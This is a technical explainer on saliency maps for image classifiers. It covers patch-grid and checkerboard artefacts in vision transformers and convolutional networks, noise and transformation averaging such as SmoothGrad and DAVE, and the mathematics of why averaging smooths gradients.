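# Averaging saliency maps over input transformations: removing patch artefacts and staying faithful to the model

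## Saliency maps, image patches and the idea of averaging

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, is an array of numbers that score how much each pixel of an image mattered to a model's output. Researchers usually display it as a heatmap the size of the original image. The model is most often a classifier, a neural network that takes in a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "gazelle" or "ship". People compute saliency maps to find out which parts of the photograph produced a score, for instance whether a network recognises ships by the hull or by the surrounding water.

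Dozens of methods produce saliency maps. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey them as different ways to distribute credit or blame for one prediction among the input features, and argue that none is free of assumptions. Nearly all the methods that matter for averaging start from a derivative.

### Gradients as pixel scores

The input gradient is the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel value. If S(x) is the score that a network gives to one class for the image x, the gradient's entry for pixel i is the rate at which S changes when pixel i alone becomes slightly brighter. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains that backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all these rates with one forward and one backward pass. Estimating them by changing each pixel in turn would require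 running the network again for every pixel. A colour pixel has three values (red, green, blue) and so three derivatives. To get one number per pixel for the map, some authors add up the absolute values and others keep the largest.

A close relative, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the value of the pixel itself. A toy model shows how far apart the two can be. Take an image of three pixels, where 0 means black and 1 means white, and let the class score be

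S = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃

For the image (0.5, 0.2, 0) the score is 1 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.8. The input gradient is the list of coefficients, (2, −1, 3). Gradient times input is (1, −0.2, 0), and its entries add up to the score, so it is natural to read each one as that pixel's contribution. The third pixel has the largest value in the gradient because brightening it would raise the score fastest, but it has the value 0 in gradient times input because it is black. Both maps are correct, but the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a change in each pixel, while gradient times input measures each pixel's share of the current score. If black has the value 0, gradient times input can never highlight a black pixel, even when it belongs to the object being classified. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a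 white background.

In a deep network, unlike the toy model, the gradient varies from image to image, and it can differ considerably between two images that look identical to a person. Raw gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the whole picture and only roughly concentrated on the object. A map's appearance also depends on how it is displayed. Smilkov and colleagues capped the values at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. They also found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs, while the sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in their dataset.

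### Patches and the grid

Gradient maps came into use with convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the image and build larger features from local ones. A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches and turns each patch into a token (a list of numbers). The tokens then exchange information through layers of self-attention, in which the network computes for each image how strongly each token draws on every other.

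The standard example is ViT-B/16, where 16 is the width of a patch in pixels. An input image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 / 16 = 14 patches along each side, so 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 = 256 pixels, or 768 colour values. The network puts these values in one list and multiplies it by a learned matrix to get the patch's token. It also uses a class token, which belongs to no patch and collects information for the final answer. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) therefore counts 197 tokens for this model.

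Everything after the first step works on tokens, and several methods for ViTs score the 196 patches and enlarge the result to the size of the picture. This loses the detail within each patch. A single patch may contain a bird's eye, the base of its beak and some sky, but it gets only one score. The network can treat these parts differently because the learned matrix has a separate weight for each of the 768 values, so two neighbouring pixels in the same patch may affect the network's score very differently. Only a pixel-level map could show these differences.

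Pixel-level maps of ViTs often show the patches as well. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) compared two convolutional networks with a ViT-B/16 and noticed a "visible patchwise structure" only in the transformer's maps. Their maps score the pixels of a training image for their influence on a later prediction, but they too come from input gradients. The scores often looked uniform within a patch and jumped at its border. Bacha and George trace the effect to the step that turns patches into tokens. In *DAVE*, which proposes a new attribution method for ViTs, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) describe similar grids in the maps of several older methods and suspect the attention layers too. They think these artefacts are why so many methods produce only coarse patch scores.

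A patch-grid artefact is a pattern in a saliency map that repeats at intervals of the patch size and does not move with the content of the image. If a photograph of a dog is shifted five pixels to the right, the dog's outline in the map should shift five pixels too. The grid stays where it was, so the map is not equivariant, meaning that it does not move exactly as the image moves. Wróbel and colleagues show a milder form of the same failure in two recent methods for transformers, AttnLRP and LeGrad. After the image was rotated by 5 degrees and shifted 20 pixels sideways and 8 vertically, the maps no longer marked the same features of the object.

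### Two ways of averaging

The older remedy, noise averaging, aims at speckle. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that much of the speckle comes from derivatives that fluctuate over tiny distances, and proposed to replace the map at one image by the average over its near neighbours. Their method, SmoothGrad, makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a map M for every copy and takes the mean:

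SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + ε₁) + M(x + ε₂) + … + M(x + εₙ)]

Each ε is a noise image with pixel values drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The method's only settings are σ and n. Smilkov and colleagues recommended a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values, or roughly 25 to 50 for pixels running from 0 to 255. The speckle remained when they used less noise, while the structure of the picture began to disappear when they used more. They saw little change beyond 50 samples, though they used 100 for one figure of handwritten digits.

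These numbers were chosen by visual inspection. The paper treats measuring map quality as an unsolved problem, and its main comparison relies on inspecting 200 images by eye. The ideal noise level varied from image to image, and the gain was largest for objects on a plain background. The images were run through Inception v3, a convolutional network, so the original settings were not tested on a model that uses patches. When Bacha and George applied the same averaging to their ViT, with a noise level of 0.1 and 20 samples, the tiles remained. This is not very surprising, since added noise changes the pixel values but does not move the patch borders.

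The newer remedy, transformation averaging, moves the image relative to the patch borders. It transforms the image, explains the transformed copy, moves the resulting map back, and averages the maps over many such rounds. If τ is a random movement and τ⁻¹ is the movement that undoes it, the result is the mean of τ⁻¹(M(τ(x))) over many draws of τ. Suppose a dog's eye is in column 100 of the image and a patch border is at column 112. After a shift of five pixels to the right, the eye is in column 105, and a good map marks it there. Moving the map back returns the mark to column 100. The border was still at column 112 in the shifted copy, however, so moving the map back puts the border's trace in column 107. Over many different shifts, the marks for the eye accumulate in one place while the traces of the border spread out.

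DAVE is the most fully worked-out version for ViTs. Wróbel and colleagues flip the image left to right in half of the draws, rotate it by up to 20 degrees either way, and shift it by up to a tenth of its width and height. Pixels that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite one. For a 224-pixel image, the shift can reach 22 pixels, more than the width of a patch. They average 50 such draws and add noise in each, so the method also includes noise averaging. They average the network's effective transformation, which differs slightly from the ordinary gradient: it is the linear map that the network applies to this image with its attention weights and gates held fixed. Finally, they multiply the average by the input, as in gradient times input.

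### Readable maps and faithful maps

Both remedies make maps easier to look at, but not necessarily more faithful to the model. The word "noise" is a little misleading, because the speckle in a gradient map is a property of the function the network computes, unlike the grain that a camera adds to a photograph taken in bad light. Mucsányi and colleagues stress that the gradient gives the true rate at which the score responds to a very small change in each pixel, but also that a list of such rates drastically simplifies what caused the prediction. It therefore remains open whether the speckle is worth showing. Smilkov and colleagues conceded at the outset that they could not tell whether the noise reflected "an underlying truth" about how networks classify, and eight years later Bacha and George still called the matter uncertain.

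The grid raises the same difficulty more sharply. If a ViT's learned matrix put unusually large weights on the pixels along the rim of each patch, a small change to a rim pixel would move the score more than an equal change in the middle. A map with bright grid lines would then be correct, and transformation averaging would remove the lines. Wróbel and colleagues accept that the patterns they remove "contribute to the model's overall behavior", but argue that a pattern that hardly varies between images does little to explain why a particular image got its score. That seems right for a reader who wants to know what in the picture made the network answer "gazelle", but it is much less convincing for someone who wants to know how the network would react to small disturbances, since the grid may be what they are looking for.

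The opposite error is to trust a map because it looks sensible. Mucsányi and colleagues call this confirmation bias, in which the viewer checks the map against where a person would look instead of against the model. Their example is Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. It produces crisp outlines of objects even after an experimenter has replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, so its maps are readable but have very little to do with the model.

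Researchers call the missing quality faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) adopts a broad definition, the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, uses a stricter definition for images, under which the map should mark all regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Neither definition can be computed as stated, and the tests that measure faithfulness specify it in different ways.

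- Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in score that a map predicts for a random alteration of the image and the change that actually occurs.
- Sufficiency is the fall in the score when only the top-ranked features remain, so a small fall counts as faithful.
- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when those top-ranked features disappear, so a large fall counts as faithful.
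- Deletion and insertion tests remove or add pixels step by step in the order of their scores and follow the model's output along the way.
- Remove-and-retrain tests erase the top-ranked pixels from the images, train a new model on what is left, and take a large loss of accuracy as evidence that those pixels mattered.
- Randomisation checks scramble the model's weights or its training labels and fail any map that hardly changes.
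- Known-cue tests train a model on images with a planted giveaway, such as a caption naming the class, and check whether the map marks it.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a model's score is 0.6 if at least one of the pixels A and B is bright, plus 0.3 if pixel C is bright. All three are bright, so the score is 0.9. One map ranks A first and another ranks C first. Keeping only A leaves a score of 0.6 and keeping only C leaves 0.3, so the first map is more faithful by sufficiency. Deleting A doesn't change the score, because B is still bright, while deleting C lowers it by 0.3, so the second map is more faithful by comprehensiveness. Such redundancy is common in photographs, where a network may need only one of a dog's two ears to recognise it.

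Some scores barely separate attribution methods. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) scored 13 methods on eight networks using faithfulness correlation, a standard measure of how well pixel scores agree with the changes in output when pixels are altered. Every average fell between −0.072 and 0.085, while the spread from image to image was about 0.23. With their settings, which included only 20 random alterations per image, SmoothGrad could not be distinguished from the plain gradient, nor could either be distinguished from the other methods.

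Localisation scores are steadier, and papers on saliency maps often rely on them. They measure the share of a map's positive mass that falls on the object, usually inside a hand-drawn box. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains that this is only a proxy for faithfulness, because if a classifier uses an object's surroundings, a map that correctly marks them scores badly. For the network that recognises ships by the water, a faithful map would mark the water instead of the ship.

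## Where grid and checkerboard patterns come from

A bright grid line outside the object lowers a localisation score wherever the line came from. For faithfulness, the origin matters, because some regular patterns are part of the function the network computes, while others come from enlarging a small map for display. Papers use "artefact" for at least four things: traces of the projection that turns patches into tokens, traces of downsampling in convolutional networks, the blocks of an enlarged coarse map, and odd tokens deep inside a transformer.

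These patterns also respond differently to transformation averaging, which spreads out only patterns that stay fixed while the image moves. A pattern that moves with the image lines up again when the saliency maps are transformed back, so averaging preserves it, as it does the object's outline.

### The patch projection

The first step of a ViT is simple enough to work out exactly. Write xₚ for the list of 768 colour values in patch p, and tₚ for the patch's token. Then

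tₚ = E xₚ + bₚ

where E is the learned matrix, the same for every patch, and bₚ is a constant. This constant includes the positional embedding, a learned vector that marks where in the image the patch lies. The pixels of patch p can reach the class score S only through tₚ, so by the chain rule

∂S/∂xₚ = Eᵀ gₚ, where gₚ = ∂S/∂tₚ

and Eᵀ is E with its rows and columns swapped. The token gradient gₚ sums up everything that the later layers do with the patch, and it differs from patch to patch and from image to image. Eᵀ never changes. Each row of E is a filter that one could display as a colour picture of 16 by 16 pixels. The gradient inside any patch is a weighted sum of these same pictures, with the entries of gₚ as the weights.

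For example, suppose a strip of six pixels is split into three patches of two, each token is a single number, and E = (3, 1). If the token gradients are 1, 2 and −1, the input gradient is (3, 1, 6, 2, −3, −1). Regardless of the image, the gradient at the left pixel of each patch is three times the gradient at the right pixel. The gradient also jumps at the patch borders, from 1 to 6 and from 2 to −3.

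In ViT-B/16 a token has 768 numbers, so the filters can combine in many more ways and the texture repeats only on average, not exactly. Let eⱼ be column j of E, which holds the weights that connect pixel value j to the token. The gradient at that pixel value is the inner product of eⱼ and gₚ. If the token gradients have no preferred direction, the squared gradient averaged over many patches is proportional to the squared length of eⱼ. Positions with large weights are therefore brighter on average, which gives a pattern with a period of 16 pixels. The break at the border occurs because nothing in the formula links the last column of pixels in one patch to the first column in the next. In a convolution with small overlapping filters, neighbouring pixels share most of their outputs, which links their gradients.

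Bacha and George attribute the tiles in their ViT maps to backpropagation, which they say computes gradients independently within each patch and so limits the map's resolution to the patch size. The formula supports only part of this. Self-attention lets every patch affect every other, so the token gradients are not independent, and Eᵀgₚ can vary from pixel to pixel within a patch. A likelier reason for the uniform look is that neighbouring token gradients differ in size. If one is ten times as large as the next, its whole patch looks bright and its neighbour dark, and combining the three colour channels evens out some of the detail within each patch.

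The formula also explains why the tiles survived noise averaging. Noise changes the token gradients from copy to copy but does not change E, so

average of Eᵀgₚ over the copies = Eᵀ × (average of gₚ over the copies)

Noise averaging stabilises the weights but does not change the filters. The tiles are clearly visible in the published maps, but Bacha and George do not quantify how strong they are.

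The effective transformation in Wróbel and colleagues' method also ends with the factor Eᵀ. Holding the attention weights and gates fixed changes gₚ but leaves Eᵀ in place, because the projection is already linear. In their example maps, the grid remains after this step and disappears once they average over transformed copies, before they add any noise. A pattern fixed to the frame would behave this way. However, the evidence is again a set of pictures, and it does not show whether the grid comes from the projection or the attention layers.

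Shifts by a whole number of patches cannot remove the grid, because after 16 or 32 pixels borders fall on borders again.

The available measurements of how much the grid's position matters come from a different task, labelling every pixel of a street scene. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) calls the grid's starting point its phase. Patches 16 pixels wide allow 16 × 16 = 256 phases. Ercan ran ViTs at four phases half a patch apart, realigned the outputs and averaged them. For one model trained on synthetic scenes and tested on real ones, this raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 51.94 to 52.76 per cent. A score restricted to pixels close to a boundary, where a patch is most likely to contain two kinds of object, rose from 30.65 to 31.62. These gains are small, and some of the benefit may come from averaging any four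 predictions. But averaging would have changed nothing if the four outputs had agreed, so the grid's placement affects the network's answers. At least some of what a saliency map shows at patch borders may therefore be a true property of the model.

### Strides and pooling in convolutional networks

Convolutional networks produce a finer pattern, the checkerboard, when they shrink their internal maps. One way to shrink a map is to use a stride, moving the filter more than one pixel at a time. A filter three pixels wide that moves along a row in steps of two covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each feed two outputs, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 feed only one. If every weight and every output gradient equals 1, the gradients for pixels 2 to 6 are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. In two dimensions, the same unevenness makes a checkerboard.

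Max-pooling, the other common way to downsample, keeps only the largest value in each small block. If a block of four holds 3, 7, 5 and 1, the output is 7. In the backward pass, the position that held the 7 gets the whole gradient and the other three get zero, which leaves isolated spikes in the gradient. Average-pooling would output 4 and give each position a quarter of the gradient, so the gradient would be smooth across the block.

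Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured these effects while developing FORGrad, a filter that removes fine detail from gradients. They used the Fourier transform to split each map into waves from coarse to fine, averaged their strength over all directions, and fitted a straight line to strength against frequency. A steeply falling line means the map is mostly coarse, and a slope near zero means it contains a lot of fine detail. They computed this slope for the gradient at every layer of a ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, working back from the output to the input.

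The slope jumped towards zero at each downsampling step and stayed fairly level in between. The gradient showed no strong pattern near the output, but a checkerboard appeared after the first downsampling step on the way back. An untrained ResNet50 gave almost the same profile, which is good evidence that the pattern comes from the architecture rather than from training. When Muzellec and colleagues switched to average-pooling, the gradients had clearly less fine detail, although a little remained at the highest frequencies.

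The maps change size at each downsampling step, and this alone affects the slope, so a jump within one network is hard to interpret. Comparing two networks at the same layer avoids this problem. But in the modified ResNet50, average-pooling replaced both the strided convolutions and the max-pooling, so the comparison cannot separate their contributions.

Their tests on VGG16, an older network that shrinks its feature maps only by max-pooling, are more informative. The ordinary convolutions smoothed the gradient and each max-pooling step roughened it again, while average-pooling left less fine detail than the convolutions did. Setting the max-pooling stride to 1, so that the blocks overlap, also reduced the fine detail, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference. The paper measured these effects, but not the tiles in the ViT maps. It plots the slopes without tabulating their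 values, so the direction of each effect is much easier to read than its size.

Checkerboards are only partly fixed in place. The number of outputs a pixel feeds depends only on its position in the frame. The pixel that a max-pooling block selects depends on the picture, but the block's borders do not move, so shifting the picture by one pixel regroups the pixels and often changes which one is selected. Small shifts should therefore break up both patterns. A shift of 32 pixels should not, because a ResNet50 reduces a 224 × 224 image to a 7 × 7 grid, so all its blocks line up again after 224 / 7 = 32 pixels.

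FORGrad helped a ViT less than it helped convolutional networks. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to transformers' smoother gradients and their lack of max-pooling and striding. ViTs do lack max-pooling, but they use striding. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, explains that cutting an image into patches and projecting them is equivalent to a single convolution whose filter width and stride both equal the patch size. A ViT-B/16 therefore has a stride of 16 in its first step. Its filters do not overlap, so each pixel feeds exactly one token. This prevents the uneven coverage in the example above, but the stride still leaves the patch grid.

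The spacing of the grid suggests another reason for the weaker result. The finest checkerboard alternates from pixel to pixel, which makes 112 cycles across a 224-pixel image, so a filter can remove it without affecting the shapes of most objects. The patch grid makes only 14 cycles, so a filter strict enough to remove it completely would also remove every detail finer than a patch. Muzellec and colleagues also left open the possibility that a different phenomenon occurs in transformers.

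### Blocks from enlarging a coarse map

Some saliency maps look blocky because the method computes only a few dozen numbers. Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods, works on the network's last feature map, a stack of small images that each record how strongly one learned feature is present at each place. It weights each image by its average gradient, adds them up, keeps the positive values and stretches the result to the size of the photograph.

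Nishankar and colleagues isolated the effect of the stretching in three transformers that shrink their maps in stages, Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S. All three end with a feature map of 7 by 7 cells, so Grad-CAM produces 49 numbers, and each cell becomes 32 pixels wide when the map is enlarged. Swin computes attention inside square windows that shift from layer to layer, but the blocks don't depend on this, since they were at least as visible in PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, which have no shifted windows. Grad-CAM++, a variant that computes the weights differently, gave the same blocks because it uses the same 49 cells. The evidence consists of pictures of the raw cells next to the enlarged maps, which is enough here because the arithmetic makes another cause unlikely.

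The 32-pixel cells are fixed to the frame, so shifting the image by less than a cell changes which part of the picture each cell covers. Averaging the realigned maps would soften the block edges. This is the least controversial use of transformation averaging, because the edges come from enlarging the coarse map and carry no information about the model. Even after averaging, the map still summarises only the last layer and does not measure individual pixels.

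Gradient maps of Swin have no such blocks because they have a value for every pixel. Nishankar and colleagues noticed a finer texture in them that seemed to line up with the attention windows, which they report as an impression, not a measurement. They also suggest that window borders explain why VarGrad, a noise-based method, was so unstable on Swin. They say added noise can push tokens near the edge of a window across it. That cannot be right as stated, because a token's window depends on its position, and noise changes only its values.

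### Odd tokens and position patterns inside transformers

Researchers have also found grids and bright spots in a ViT's features, which are its intermediate tokens, and in its attention maps, which record how strongly the class token draws on each patch. These are not saliency maps, and a spot in one need not appear in the other. By the chain rule, anything that happens after the projection can affect the pixel gradients only through the token gradient gₚ. It can make a whole patch brighter or darker and change the mixture of filters in it, but the filters themselves come from E.

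The best-known case is a small number of tokens with very large values. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) measured the norm (vector length) of each token in DINOv2, a family of ViTs trained without labels. In the largest model, most norms were below 100, but 2.37 per cent of tokens exceeded 150, and these outliers had roughly ten times the norm of the other tokens. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, once the model was about a third of the way through training, and mainly in patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

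To find out what these outlier tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens. The models predicted a patch's position correctly 41.7 per cent of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8 per cent of the time from an outlier. Outliers were better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft, they gave 79.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 17.1 per cent for ordinary tokens and 87.3 per cent for the class token. They concluded that the network uses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. When Darcet and colleagues trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch, the outliers disappeared from the patch tokens. One register was enough to remove the visible spots from the attention maps.

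This evidence is unusually solid because it combines measurements with an intervention. It also implies that shifting the image is an unreliable way to remove outliers. Where an outlier appears depends on where the image has plain background, so after a small shift it may stay on the same piece of background, in which case averaging would preserve it, or move to a neighbouring patch, in which case averaging would blur it.

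*Denoising Vision Transformers* (Yang, Luo et al., 2024) traces a different, grid-like pattern in ViT features to the positional embeddings. This pattern kept roughly the same position across the frames of a video while the scene changed. Given an input of zeros, DINOv2 produced features with much the same pattern as for a photograph of a cat. All patches of such an input are identical, so only the positional embeddings can make their tokens differ. A version of the model trained without positional embeddings did not show the pattern.

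All three observations rest on pictures of feature maps. To support them with numbers, Yang and colleagues split the features into a part that depends on the image content, a part that depends only on position, and a remainder. They then measured how strongly the raw features and each of the first two parts depend on the patch's coordinates, using a coefficient from 0 to 1. For DINOv2, the raw features scored 0.44, the positional part 0.54 and the content part 0.22. For CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, the corresponding scores were much closer together, at 0.11, 0.14 and 0.08. Yang and colleagues treat these values only as indicators, because there is no true version of the pattern to compare them with.

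Yang and colleagues separated image content from the positional pattern by using many randomly cropped, resized and flipped views of each image, reasoning that the content moves with the view while the pattern does not. They then measured how well the features could be used to label the regions of an image. The raw features scored 65.35. In a control experiment, combining the views without modelling the positional pattern raised the score to 67.81, and modelling the pattern separately raised it to 70.82. Combining views therefore gave a little under half of the gain. These figures are for features and cannot be carried over to saliency maps, but they suggest that moving the image weakens a fixed pattern without fully removing it.

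In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis of high-norm tokens to more models. They confirmed much of the original account, but found that a bright spot in an attention map is not always a high-norm token. In DINOv2-L, a patch could dominate the attention map yet have an ordinary norm. They also found that high-norm tokens do not require a very large model. OpenCLIP-B, which has fewer than 300 million parameters, had at least as many as the larger OpenCLIP-H. Registers again cleared the attention maps of DINOv2, the only model for which a trained version with registers was available, but Baxevanakis and colleagues consider the cause of the high-norm tokens an open question.

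For their experiments on what the tokens contain, Baxevanakis and colleagues defined outliers as the 2 per cent of tokens with the largest norms in each model, so even a model whose maps look clean has outliers. The results for Swin and PVT-v2, transformers that shrink their maps in stages, need particular care. In Swin, the high-norm tokens clustered in coherent regions of the picture, so they probably move with it when it is shifted. In PVT-v2, a linear model predicted the position of every outlier correctly, compared with 37.84 per cent of ordinary tokens. The researchers suggest that these tokens preserve the coarse layout of the image as the network shrinks it. Another possibility is that the outlier always sits in the same cell. On a map of 7 by 7 cells, 2 per cent is about one token per image, so its position would then be trivial to predict. It would also be fixed to the frame, and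 shifting the image would spread out its trace.

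## Theory of averaging over added noise

Adding noise changes an image's pixel values without moving its content, so the theory of noise averaging concerns how the class score varies with those values. For input gradients, the average map in the limit of many noisy copies is exactly the gradient of a different, smoother model.

### The gradient of a smoother model

Let p be the probability density of the noise. The average score over all noisy copies of an image x is

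S̃(x) = ∫ S(x + ε) p(ε) dε

This operation is a convolution of the score with the noise density. It replaces the score at one image by a weighted mean of the scores of the images around it, with weights that fall with distance. The noise does not depend on x, so the derivative with respect to x can move inside the integral:

∇S̃(x) = ∫ ∇S(x + ε) p(ε) dε

The right-hand side is the average that SmoothGrad estimates from a finite number of copies, and S̃ is the surrogate model whose gradient the map shows. According to Sarpong and Commey, the second step requires the score to be integrable over any bounded region and its gradient to grow no faster than a polynomial. ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, meet these conditions despite their kinks.

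A single ReLU shows the difference between the two models. If S(x) = max(0, x), the raw gradient is 0 for any negative x and 1 for any positive x. With σ = 0.1, the surrogate's gradient is the probability that x + ε is positive, which is 0.31 at x = −0.05 and 0.69 at x = 0.05. The raw gradient jumps between these two inputs, while the surrogate's gradient changes gradually, and each is the correct derivative of its own function.

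In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) prove that the average over n copies is an unbiased estimate of the surrogate's gradient and converges to it as n grows. More copies therefore reduce the random error in the map, but they do not change the difference between the surrogate's gradient and the original model's. The squared size of this difference, summed over a dataset, is the explanation gap, which depends on the noise and the network.

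The result also depends on which steps come before the averaging. If a pixel's derivative is +2 in half of the copies and −2 in the other half, the signed average is 0 but the average of the absolute values is 2. Sarpong and Commey point out that a map averaged from absolute values is no longer the gradient of a smoothed model, so anyone who wants absolute values for display should take them after averaging. The order also matters for gradient times input. Multiplying each copy's gradient by that copy's noisy pixels before averaging adds a term equal to σ² times the average second derivative. Averaging the gradients first and then multiplying by the clean image avoids this term.

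DAVE multiplies last, but it averages the effective transformation, which is generally not the gradient of the score. Wróbel and colleagues prove that noise averaging convolves this transformation with the noise density. The averaged map therefore varies smoothly from one image to the next, though it need not be the gradient of any model. For ordinary ViTs, they also fade the image as they add noise. For each draw, they pick t between 0 and 0.5, multiply the image by 1 − t and add noise with a standard deviation of √(1 − (1 − t)²). At t = 0.5, the image has half its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87, on a scale where pixel values are meant to have a variance near 1. DAVE therefore averages around faded versions of the image as well as the image itself.

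### The slope of the best linear fit

The same average has a second reading that involves no derivatives. Suppose someone computes the score for a large cloud of noisy copies and fits a linear formula to the results by least squares. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove that the fitted coefficients equal the expected SmoothGrad map. For independent Gaussian noise, the value for pixel i is

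cov(S(x + ε), εᵢ) / σ²

so it measures how closely the score moves together with the noise on that pixel. The proof uses Stein's lemma, which links the covariance between a Gaussian variable and a function of it to the function's average derivative.

The result is easy to check with a cubic score. Let S(x) = x³ and explain the input x = 0, where the raw gradient is 0. The derivative at a noisy copy is 3ε², whose average is 3σ². The covariance of ε³ and ε is the average of ε⁴, which is 3σ⁴ for Gaussian noise, and dividing this by σ² also gives 3σ². With σ = 0.5, both calculations give a slope of 0.75.

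The fit is a basic form of LIME, a widely used method that explains a prediction by altering the input many times and fitting a simple formula to the outputs. Agarwal and colleagues' version, C-LIME, uses Gaussian noise, weights every copy equally and omits LIME's penalty for complicated formulas, so the theorem does not cover LIME as most people run it. The fit is also why the averaged map is optimal by the infidelity measure when the test alters the image with the same Gaussian noise.

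The best linear fit can still be a poor one. If the score falls equally whether a pixel becomes brighter or darker, the fitted slope is zero at any noise level, even though the pixel matters. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) states more generally that averaging gradients over symmetric noise picks up only the part of the score that changes in opposite directions when the same noise is added to the image and when it is subtracted.

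In principle, the covariance formula can be used to compute a SmoothGrad map for a model whose gradients are unavailable, but it needs far more copies. In Agarwal and colleagues' bounds, the number of copies needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs for SmoothGrad, but with the number of inputs times its logarithm for C-LIME. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Their experiments, on synthetic data and tables from online shopping and finance, needed fewer copies than the bounds imply, and SmoothGrad again converged faster.

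### Fast and slow changes in the score

Convolution with a Gaussian removes some features of the score and preserves others, and a sine wave shows which. Suppose that as the value x of one pixel changes, the score contains a ripple sin(wx), where a larger w means a faster ripple. In a noisy copy the ripple becomes

sin(w(x + ε)) = sin(wx) cos(wε) + cos(wx) sin(wε)

The second term averages to zero because the noise is negative as often as positive. The average of cos(wε) is exp(−σ²w²/2), so noise averaging multiplies the ripple by this factor and leaves its shape unchanged.

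In this example, pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.15, which is within the range Smilkov and colleagues recommended. For w = 5, one full wave is longer than the pixel's whole range. The exponent is −0.0225 × 25 / 2 = −0.28, so about 0.75 of the ripple remains. For w = 20, about three waves fit into the range, the exponent is −4.5, and only about 0.01 remains.

Fast ripples matter because differentiation exaggerates them. The derivative of sin(wx) is w cos(wx), so a ripple four times as fast has a gradient four times as large. Consider the score

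S(x) = sin(5x) + 0.2 sin(20x)

whose fast ripple is only a fifth as high as its slow wave. At x = 0, the slow wave contributes 5 to the gradient and the fast ripple contributes 4, so a barely visible wiggle supplies almost half of the raw value. After averaging, the contributions are 3.77 and 0.04. The wiggle has practically gone, but a quarter of the slow wave's slope has gone with it.

Mehrpanah and colleagues prove two general theorems, that the gradient amplifies high frequencies and that any perturbation suppresses them. Together these effects make a band-pass filter, which favours a middle range of frequencies. For SmoothGrad, the combined factor at frequency w is w × exp(−σ²w²/2), which is largest at w = 1/σ. That is about 7 for σ = 0.15 and 20 for σ = 0.05, so changing the noise level also changes which variations in the score dominate the map.

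"Any perturbation" is a little too broad, because the proof requires noise with a probability density. If the noise could only be +h or −h, the factor would be cos(wh), which returns to 1 for some very fast ripples. The shape of the density also matters. Zhou, Ma and colleagues propose several alternatives to the Gaussian, including a rectangular density that makes every value in an interval equally likely. The Gaussian factor is always positive, but rectangular noise with the same standard deviation of 0.15 multiplies the ripple at w = 20 by about −0.17, which leaves about a sixth of it and reverses its sign.

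A paper from 2018 seems to contradict all this. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, conclude that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth. They expand the average as a Taylor series and find the ordinary gradient plus terms with higher derivatives and even powers of σ, but no separate smoothing term. For the ripple sin(wx), their series is

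w cos(wx) × (1 − σ²w²/2 + σ⁴w⁴/8 − …)

The bracket is the series for exp(−σ²w²/2), so the higher-order terms account for the smoothing. Their theorem also requires the score to be differentiable many times. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its higher derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the series would give no change from averaging. The convolution result still applies to ReLU networks because it doesn't use higher derivatives.

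### Why this is not a spatial blur

The frequency w describes how the score changes as pixel values change. It is unrelated to how quickly the map changes from one pixel to the next. Noise averaging takes the mean of n saliency values for the same pixel without using the positions of other pixels, whereas a blur would mix each pixel's saliency with that of its neighbours.

Suppose the score is sin(20m), where m is the mean of the 256 values in one colour channel of a patch. If the noise is independent across pixels, taking the mean reduces its standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.15 / 16 = 0.009. Averaging the score over this noise keeps about 98 per cent of the sine's amplitude, compared with 1 per cent when the sine depends on a single pixel. Now let m be the sum of every other pixel minus the sum of the rest, again divided by 256. The gradient then alternates in sign from pixel to pixel,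 but the noise in m is just as small, so averaging preserves this checkerboard as well as it preserves the uniform gradient in the first example.

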